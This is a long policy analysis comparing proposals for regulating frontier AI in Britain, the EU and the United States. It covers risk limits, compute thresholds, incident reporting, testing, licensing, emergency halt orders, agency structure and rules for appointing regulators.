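The argument about speed is a good reason to keep detailed standards out of statute, and perhaps to let outside bodies write them, but it is a weaker reason to do without a public authority. Government would still have to authorise and oversee the private bodies, and lawmakers would still have to decide how safe a developer must be to earn protection from lawsuits. Competition might improve the bodies' methods, or it might push them to go easier on developers. Ball includes safeguards against that, but somebody has to enforce them.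 A reckless developer could also decline to take part.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and some of them have a different objection. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that in February 2026 witnesses from three of them told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. They argued that specialists in each sector are better placed to regulate a general-purpose technology. But none of the three can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The government acknowledged in 2021 that a sector-led approach can produce contradictory rules and overlapping mandates, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

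Ritchie's own reply is that countries regulate both how people drive cars and whether cars have seatbelts. An authority can ask a developer once to make a model resistant to jailbreaks, instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the model and cannot fix it.

Others think that a country such as Britain should get the best foreign models it can. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, a British ban on the model would not keep the virus out, and Britain might lack the model it needed to find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this but thinks it overstated. He argues that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, so access to the model might not help defenders much. And a national ban can prevent some harms, such as those from a model that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children.

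### The division of roles in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps and put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first. Under its plan, ministers would set the risk limit, the AI Security Institute would provide evidence, and a separate regulator would handle enforcement. The regulator could act during training as well as at release, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

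This is roughly what Tucker's tests imply. It could most easily go wrong over who writes the technical standard. Ministers lack the expertise, the committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and a regulator that chooses its own pass marks is close to setting the risk limit.

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Companies might find one body easier to deal with. But a power to "set policy" could easily include setting the risk limit, so a drafter who followed this model would need to reserve that decision expressly for ministers or Parliament.

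The government has taken up parts of the Commons committee's plan without committing to a regulator. On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of Commons committee chairs, that elected governments must shape AI's future. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

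In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the business committee, wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. The announcement gave ministers and the institute more to do, but it gave no one the power to compel a developer to do anything. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee report, so its formal response is due in mid-January 2027.

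### A hard case: publishing a model's weights

Ball says that whether to allow open models at the frontier is a matter of "both technocracy and politics". In 2025 he thought their benefits probably outweighed the added risk, but he accepted that this could change. The decision is a difficult case for the Commons committee's division of roles.

Suppose ministers have banned the publication of weights that give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer applies to publish a model. The AI Security Institute removes the safeguards, as someone who downloaded the model might, and runs trials with volunteers. The results are noisy, and the institute estimates a 5% chance that the model would give such help. The regulator must then approve or reject the application.

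The answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let W be the number of times worse it is to publish a model that exceeds the limit than to hold back one that does not. If p is the chance that the model exceeds the limit, the expected harm from publishing is pW and the expected harm from refusing is 1 − p. Publishing is the better choice only when:

p < 1 / (1 + W)

If W is 9, the regulator should approve anything below a 10% chance, and this model passes. If W is 99, the cut-off is 1%, and the model fails on the same evidence. Ministers who wrote only "substantial help" have left the regulator to choose W. Choosing W means weighing lives at risk against open research and cheaper access for universities, which is the kind of judgement the committee wanted ministers to make.

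Judging whether a model "helps" also requires choosing what to compare it with. A model may be far more useful than a library but hardly more useful than weights that a Chinese developer published last month. The choice of comparison can decide the case, even though it looks like a detail of test design.

Ministers could set the burden of proof along with the limit. For example, they could require a developer to show that the chance of exceeding the limit is below 1% for published weights and below 10% for a hosted service, which the developer can switch off. The regulator would still need judgement, since nobody can yet estimate such chances precisely, but ministers would have made the main value choice openly. Alternatively, the regulator could refer close cases to a minister. That would put an elected politician in charge of those cases, but it would bring back the lobbying and short-term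 pressure that Majone wanted to avoid.

Setting the burden of proof in advance is the better default, because ministers then choose it before they know whose model it will block. Referral to a minister is more useful as a backstop for unforeseen cases, provided the institute publishes as much of its evidence as it safely can before the minister decides.

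## Writing the powers over compute and release

Once ministers have set a risk limit, an authority needs powers to enforce it against companies that may resist. These range from a right to receive reports to a right to order a model off the market. Legislators argue most about the stronger powers, but an authority with poor information will not know when to use them.

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission most of these powers. The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives. It grew out of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They split the draft into 11 bills to suit the House's committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has since been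 rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act.

Two proposals from outside Congress are detailed enough to compare with the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it recommends, so there is reason to examine its proposed safeguards against the regulator with some care.

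### Whom the powers cover

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments increasingly agree on the broad outlines of frontier AI rules but still disagree on definitions and scope. The four texts show how much these details matter:

- The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can dispute this, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users.
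- The FRONTIER Act covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and adds duties for richer developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.
- ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or begun to, and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.
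- Anthropic would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion.

The table applies these tests to five invented models, all on sale in both Europe and the United States.

| Model and developer | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leading company | Covered | Covered, with all duties | Covered | Covered |
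| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, same company | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, same company, distilled from its largest model | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Probably not covered | Only in the company's risk reports |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, start-up spending $3 billion a year with no revenue | Covered | Covered, with basic duties | Covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, start-up spending $600 million a year with no revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

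Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they belong in the second row or lower, however capable they are. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's largest model can make it a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to its models above the threshold. Its safety framework could leave out an equally capable model below the threshold. The government could not issue an emergency order against that model either, unless the developer had trained it on a model already under such an order.

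The fourth row shows how choosing "and" or "or" changes which companies are covered. The FRONTIER Act requires high revenue *and* high spending, so a start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell would have to report on its models but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's version requires high revenue *or* high spending, so it would cover the start-up too.

Money tests matter more when the compute threshold is low. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $110 million and a run of 10²⁵ costs about $11 million. ARI's $100 million test therefore excludes few developers that its compute test would cover. At 10²⁵ FLOP, many more companies could afford a run, and the money test is the main thing keeping small ones out.

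**Which way the threshold should move.** The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but never lower them. Raising them makes sense if cheaper chips eventually take ordinary companies past 10²⁶ FLOP, and an official who could lower them could extend his own authority without asking Congress. But algorithms also become more efficient. If Ball's figure means a fivefold gain each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 17 months, and a threshold that can only rise would miss more of the models that have it.

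The disagreement comes partly from using one compute threshold for two purposes. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds as a way to find models that might have dangerous abilities no earlier model had. Regulators would test models above the threshold and raise it if they found no such abilities. That works as long as all models below the threshold are harmless. Once a model can find thousands of serious software flaws, an authority also has to watch for models trained with less compute that can do the same, and it should lower the threshold to catch them. A drafter should let the authority raise or lower the threshold.

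**Testing for capability.** A capability test addresses the danger directly and could cover any model in the table. Both ARI and Anthropic expect the law to move towards one. But an authority would have to test a model before knowing whether the law allows it to do so. The EU starts with a compute threshold and lets the Commission designate exceptions. This seems the most practical arrangement so far, although the Commission has to hear about a small model before it can designate it.

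**Regulating the company.** Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for rules aimed at the developer instead of the model. Protecting weights from theft and supervising staff are responsibilities of the whole company. A developer may also train dozens of versions of a model, use some of them only internally, and distil others to well below any compute threshold, and a rule that applies to the company covers all of them.

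A company test alone would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model. It would also catch a firm that spends $1 billion a year on AI for placing advertisements, unless the law counted only general-purpose models. The best combination is probably a company test, met by either high revenue or high spending, and duties that cover every general-purpose model the company uses or releases. Other developers would notify the authority at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the authority could designate a smaller model based on evidence of its capabilities.

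### Receiving reports

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. An authority can therefore learn about a model before training ends.

Under the FRONTIER Act's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, and a missing statement costs $10,000 a day. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its planned training runs, the compute they will use or where they will take place. The bill does require large developers to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

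Incident reports have shorter deadlines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to the forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, and Anthropic also recommends 15. Fifteen days is too long if the authority is supposed to help contain the incident, since a stolen model can spread in hours. A developer may not understand what happened within 72 hours, but it can amend its report.

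ARI would add quarterly filings on how far AI has taken over a developer's own research, including how much compute goes to autonomous work and how often people check the results. Developers would have four business days to report a material change. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act also adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models.

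All of these reports come from the developer. An authority could check them against data-centre records, and American officials have tried to build such a system before. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. At half that speed, such a cluster completes a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. A cluster a tenth of the size completes a run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time, but its owner would not have had to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An earlier bill in the US Congress would have created one review office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing.

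The FRONTIER Act places no reporting duty on companies that rent out computing power. Export law is moving faster in this area. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. A frontier AI statute could require data-centre companies to report any customer likely to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could still split a run among several providers, so the authority would need to add up their reports, and it would receive none from providers abroad.

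### Demanding information and access

Reports contain what the developer chose to write. To check them, an authority needs access to documents, staff and the model itself.

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day, a single continuing violation would take more than a year and a half to reach a similar sum.

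The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest right of access to independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private examiners that the government would license. A very large developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The Under Secretary could see the IVO's full report and supporting material, and could order an extra private assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. But the bill gives the department no right to run its own tests on a model, even if officials suspected that the IVO had missed a danger.

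ARI would have government examiners do the work from the start, with a standing team at each developer like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. This costs more public money, but it gives officials some knowledge of what is normal inside a company, which helps when they have to judge an emergency in an afternoon.

### Setting minimum standards

Several American states require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can comply by promising very little, so the next stronger power is to set the framework's minimum contents.

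The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the FRONTIER Act becoming law, and then review them every year. The requirements would cover subjects such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and decisions to release a model or use it internally. The penalty would again be up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill's safety standard is in its definitions. A very large developer's IVO must judge whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will speed up a medicine that saves 200 lives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 20,000 people. The expected loss is 20 lives, so the model appears to pass. Many people would refuse that bargain, partly because the people at risk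 may not be those who need the medicine. Ministers or legislators ought to make this value judgement, but the bill leaves it to a private examiner using methods that an appointed official has approved.

ARI would have the regulator set binding standards for five kinds of risk and update them on a fixed cycle. Technical requirements could change, but the margin of safety could never fall below the level of the previous cycle. This would stop developers from weakening their promises when a competitor gets ahead. It could also lock in an early standard that turned out to be costly and to prevent little harm. Under ARI's plan, the whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that is a slow way to correct one bad standard. Legislators could allow faster corrections by letting the regulator relax a standard after publishing its evidence and giving them time to object.

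### Requiring tests before release

A testing rule can apply to the developer, an outside examiner or the government. It must also specify what happens if the model does badly, which is the weakest part of some proposals.

OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation eight days before Anthropic published its own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would require testing before release, but the tests could not block a release and the requirement would lapse at a deadline. The institute also objects that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. Such tests would still have some value, because a company may hesitate to release a model after officials have seen a bad result, but a company under commercial pressure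 could release it anyway.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks "before, or concurrently with" its release, so officials might not see the results until the day the model goes on sale. The IVO assesses the developer's precautions as a whole at least every six months, so a model could be released and withdrawn between two assessments. If the IVO concluded that new information overturned its earlier findings, it would then have seven days to send a further report.

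In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and proposes requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. He compares this with the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft.

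Anthropic's framework would give the agency less power over releases than aviation regulators have over new aircraft. An airline cannot put a new type of aircraft into service until the aviation agency has certified the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the agency found one of four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. One of its suggested safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would make political favouritism harder, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if its own staff found a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

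### Licensing

If a licence is required, the developer may not act until the authority agrees. The developer therefore has to wait when the authority is slow, short of staff or unsure, but could go ahead if no licence were required.

ControlAI, a campaign group, backs extensive licensing. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed separate licences for training large models, for running large computing facilities, and for new uses that extend an approved model's abilities. The licences for training and for computing facilities apply before a dangerous model exists, so they appeal to people who think the worst accidents could happen inside a laboratory. The training licence requires the most guesswork because the authority would have to judge a model that nobody has built yet. The developer's security and its plan for stopping the training run are easier to inspect in advance than the model's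 abilities.

The FRONTIER Act licenses examiners but not developers. Its registration rule resembles a licence because a large developer cannot operate without a current statement, but the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a statement that is complete and true.

Opponents of licensing worry about delay and about the power it gives officials. If 20 models a year need approval and each review takes an examining team two months, an authority with three teams can finish 18, so the queue grows by two each year. Established companies can wait longer than new ones. An official who can hold up any release also has leverage over every developer, as the events of June 2026 suggested even without a formal licence.

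American merger law offers a milder arrangement. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and can then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or get a court to stop it. A release rule could work the same way, with a waiting period that gives the authority time to test the model and a deadline that protects the developer. This is probably enough for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it if the authority later finds a problem. Publishing a model's weights is a better candidate for a true licence, because the developer could not withdraw them after an approval by default.

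Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training.

### Ordering a halt

In June, the Commerce Department used an export law to stop Anthropic's models. LawAI, a legal research institute, said it is a serious problem when the government uses powers never designed for frontier AI in this way, without due process for the company, and that legislation should fix it. The main proposals would replace this improvised approach in quite different ways.

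| | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Secretary | Senior officials named in the statute | An agency, in one option only through a court | European Commission |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm | One of four listed violations | The Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | A set period for provisional measures that no court upholds | None in the Act |
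| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | For the statute to set | Civil penalties that rise with global revenue | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FRONTIER Act sets out its procedure step by step:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
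2. The order must describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Congress gets a copy within three days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department, which then has 30 days to decide.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

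In June the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, Anthropic would have received reasons and a list of conditions for lifting the controls, a considerable improvement. But the controls could have ended before any court could review the order on anything but constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have had to publish the decision to lift the order, with any redactions, but not the provisional order itself.

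ARI puts the burden of going to court on the government. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. If they did, it would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government could still act the same evening, so the main drawback is that it would need evidence fit for a judge within three days. Officials could often manage that if they had tested the model themselves, but they might struggle if they relied on a private examiner's six-monthly report, which is another reason to give the authority its own access.

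The FRONTIER Act's penalties are high enough to affect a developer's decision. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 26,000 chips, which would cost about $1.2 million a day to rent at $2 an hour each. Defying an order could therefore cost about eight times as much as leaving the chips idle. A developer that expected a large lead over its rivals might still be tempted to defy the order, and the threat of prison is probably meant to deter such a developer.

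According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised order, but it leaves two gaps. An official could cite a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign army would use the model. The clause also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5 took less than that to train, as most of the year's Claude models did, the Secretary could not have used the new power but could still have sent the same export control letter.

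The AI Kill Switch Act could conflict with the FRONTIER Act. Two other members announced it on 23 July, the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers to use in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could cancel much of Homeland Security's power unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the clause.

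The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It does not list shutdown orders among those duties, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. California might therefore be able to create the emergency shutdown power described in its governor's recommendations, but would lose the ability to write new reporting rules through which it would learn when to use that power. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict. ARI would also let states go beyond the federal minimum.

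### Withdrawing a model, and the limits of withdrawal

Ordering a model's withdrawal does more damage than delaying its release, because hospitals, banks and software companies may already depend on it. A statute should therefore let the authority restrict only the dangerous uses where possible. The FRONTIER Act allows an order to cover particular users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could block a model's use for biology while leaving its translation service running. Anthropic would reserve restrictions on released models for extreme cases. The AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn or recalled, and refusing carries the same fine.

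The order also has to cover close copies, or the developer could make a small change and release the model under another name. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them.

All of this works for a hosted model but not for published weights, which the developer cannot recall. The FRONTIER Act's order does not cover someone who has downloaded the model and is not working with the developer, or someone who has stolen the weights. Even a law that covered everyone who held a copy would be nearly impossible to enforce at home and would have no effect abroad.

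The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a drafter can ban open weights by accident. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are public, so without an exception the requirement amounts to a ban on publishing them. Legislators may want that ban, but they should vote on it openly.

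The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment, but the developer can publish the assessment at the same time as the weights. Unless the Secretary already has grounds for an emergency order, the government has no chance to object before the weights are public.

After an open model is published, an authority can still order domestic hosting companies to stop running it. The largest open models need expensive servers, which many users rent, so such an order would make a dangerous model harder to use on a large scale. It would not stop anyone who has suitable hardware or an account at a data centre in another country.

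## Choosing the legal form, the leadership and the rules on removal

A power to halt a model works quite differently depending on who holds it and who can dismiss them. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Some members of Congress want a new agency instead. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent agency.

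### Four legal forms

The table compares the main options, with two examples of a unit inside a larger department.

| Form | Example | Who employs the staff | Who signs decisions | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | CAISI | Commerce Department | The commerce secretary, or officials acting for the secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Unit inside a department | EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | The Commission, but only EU legislators can remove its legal duties |
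| Executive agency | UK medicines regulator (MHRA) | The health department | Agency officials, in the minister's name | The minister, without an act |
| Statutory body at arm's length | UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | The body itself | Its board, or people the board authorises | Parliament, by an act |
| Multi-member commission | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The commission | The commissioners, by vote | Congress, by an act |

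A departmental unit is the quickest form to set up and the easiest to redirect, and its minister answers for everything it does. The AI Office is safer from redirection than CAISI because the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission could merge or rename the office, but it would still have to enforce those rules. However, the office has no independence from the Commission, and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it might fine are based. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that the office, the Commission and national institutions share enforcement of the Act, so enforcement depends heavily on how well they coordinate.

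An executive agency has its own chief executive and some freedom over management, but it is legally part of a department. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the British health secretary announced the abolition of Public Health England, an executive agency, and it closed the following year. An AI authority might have to give ministers unwelcome news, so it needs more protection than an executive agency has.

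A statutory body has a legal existence of its own. Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, Schedule 4*, the CMA's board exercises most of its functions, and the CMA hires its own staff, although a minister approves their number and conditions. A multi-member commission goes further by spreading the decision among several people, often from different parties. Members who disagree can publish dissents, so outsiders can see that a decision was close. However, five people take longer to decide than one, and the authority may have only an afternoon to make a decision.

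### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

When one body both promotes and regulates a technology, the two jobs can conflict, as they did at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the commission to encourage private companies to build reactors and to make sure those reactors were safe. Strict safety rules made reactors more expensive, which made it harder to encourage companies to build them. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager who ran its development programmes, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

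That didn't satisfy the critics. In the early 1970s, public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's own researchers doubted the systems would work in a serious accident. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy.

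After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found traces of the old promotional outlook at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created to separate regulation from promotion. The inquiry also recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman power to act alone in an emergency. An AI commission could similarly let its chair suspend a model for a few days while the full commission prepares to vote.

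The Commerce Department promotes American exports, and the British department that houses the AI Security Institute also tries to attract AI investment. Putting an AI regulator inside either would recreate the conflict between promotion and regulation that Congress tried to end in 1974. A separate safety regulator can become too cautious, though, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for useful things that never got built. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of making new reactors slow and expensive. This is another reason for ministers to set the risk limit, since they have to answer for lost benefits as well as accidents.

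### Whether the testers should also enforce

The 1974 act that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission created a research office inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission so that the regulator could check safety claims itself. Congress therefore kept testing and enforcement together, although some people cite the Atomic Energy Commission as a reason to separate them when regulating AI models.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that the UK's testing institute should become an independent statutory body but not a regulator. It would develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. The think tank worried that with enforcement powers the testing institute would lose its position as a trusted technical body and damage its relationship with developers. The proposed models were the National Physical Laboratory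 in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, neither of which regulates. The think tank accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI.

The paper also warned against leaving the institute's status unsettled. The government had intended its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to become independent, but that never happened, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks the centre was less effective as a result.

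ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* instead proposes turning the testing institute into a regulator, which would sit under the science department and have the power to license developers. An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. The people who found a danger could then act on it without persuading another agency.

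Licensing data centres would also add a lot of work. ControlAI's licence would start at 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 100 H100 chips can reach at peak speed. Biden's reporting rule had a threshold a thousand times higher. An institute of a few hundred researchers could easily become an inspectorate of ordinary data centres.

Aviation offers some support for the Tony Blair Institute's position. American pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend their licences. The FAA set up this arrangement in the 1970s after realising that crews did not trust it with such reports. A separate board investigates crashes, which leaves it free to criticise the FAA.

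But a pilot who reports a near miss to NASA is mostly safe from punishment for it, and a company can't have that protection when a test decides whether it may sell its model. The company has a reason to hide weaknesses from the tester even if someone else signs the order. Trust has not always secured access either. Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release.

The strongest reason to keep the testing institute separate from the regulator is probably that this makes mistakes easier to discover. Unlike a regulator that approved a model, an outside institute has no reason to defend the approval. A statute could let the regulator compel a developer to admit the institute's testers. It could also require the regulator to act on a serious finding or explain within days why it has not. This would fit the Commons committee's division of roles. The institute could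 run a confidential scheme for reporting near misses, separate from these compulsory tests.

American drafters have worried less about combining the roles. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have placed oversight of frontier developers in CAISI, which already runs voluntary tests of models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

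### Appointing the leaders

A chair who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever can grant it. The UK business secretary appoints the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for up to five years and can reappoint them. Members of the CMA's panel, a pool of experts for its in-depth cases, serve for up to eight years and can be reappointed only to finish a case. A single term is the better model for an AI authority, although eight years is a long time to be away from technical work in this field.

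Staggered terms stop one government from choosing the whole board at once. If a board has n seats with terms of T years, and vacancies arise evenly, a government in office for G years fills about this many:

A = nG / T

The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so a president fills about 5 × 4 / 7, or nearly three, in four years, which is a majority. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve Board as having seven members with staggered 14-year terms, so a president fills only two in the same period. To keep a government from filling half the seats, members' terms have to be more than twice as long as the government's, whatever the size of the board. That means terms of over eight years in the United States and over ten in Britain. However, resignations speed up turnover, and few people leave an AI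 laboratory for a ten-year public appointment.

Strong legal protection can also make appointments more political. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), studied 700 senior appointees at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. A minister who cannot give an agency orders has more to gain from putting a political ally in charge.

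A legislature can check the government's choice of leader by sharing in it. The US Senate confirms or rejects nominees, while most British select committees can only question them. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, is an exception. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Parliament could give a committee the same veto over the head of an AI authority.

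Qualifications are harder to write into law. Requiring every member to have built frontier models would fill the board with former employees of the companies it regulates, while barring those employees entirely would leave it dependent on its staff. The statute could instead require some technical experts and some members from public health, security or consumer protection. Under the CMA's statute, staff can also make up at most half of the board's appointed members, not counting the chair, which leaves room for people who can challenge the executives.

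Conflict rules for an AI authority have to cover shares as well as past jobs. Many AI researchers hold stock in their employers, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell quickly. A member with such a holding could profit from one favourable ruling. The simplest rule is to require members either to sell before taking office or to stay out of every decision that affects the company or its close competitors until they have sold. Mandatory sale is better, because there are so few frontier developers that a member who stayed out of those decisions would have little to do. The rules also need a waiting period before departing members can work for a developer again. A longer period protects the authority better but will put off more candidates.

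### How British ministers replaced a protected chair

The CMA's statute lets the business secretary remove a member for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out their duties, but not for disagreement over policy. Marcus Bokkerink nevertheless left his post as chair in January 2025, after two and a half years.

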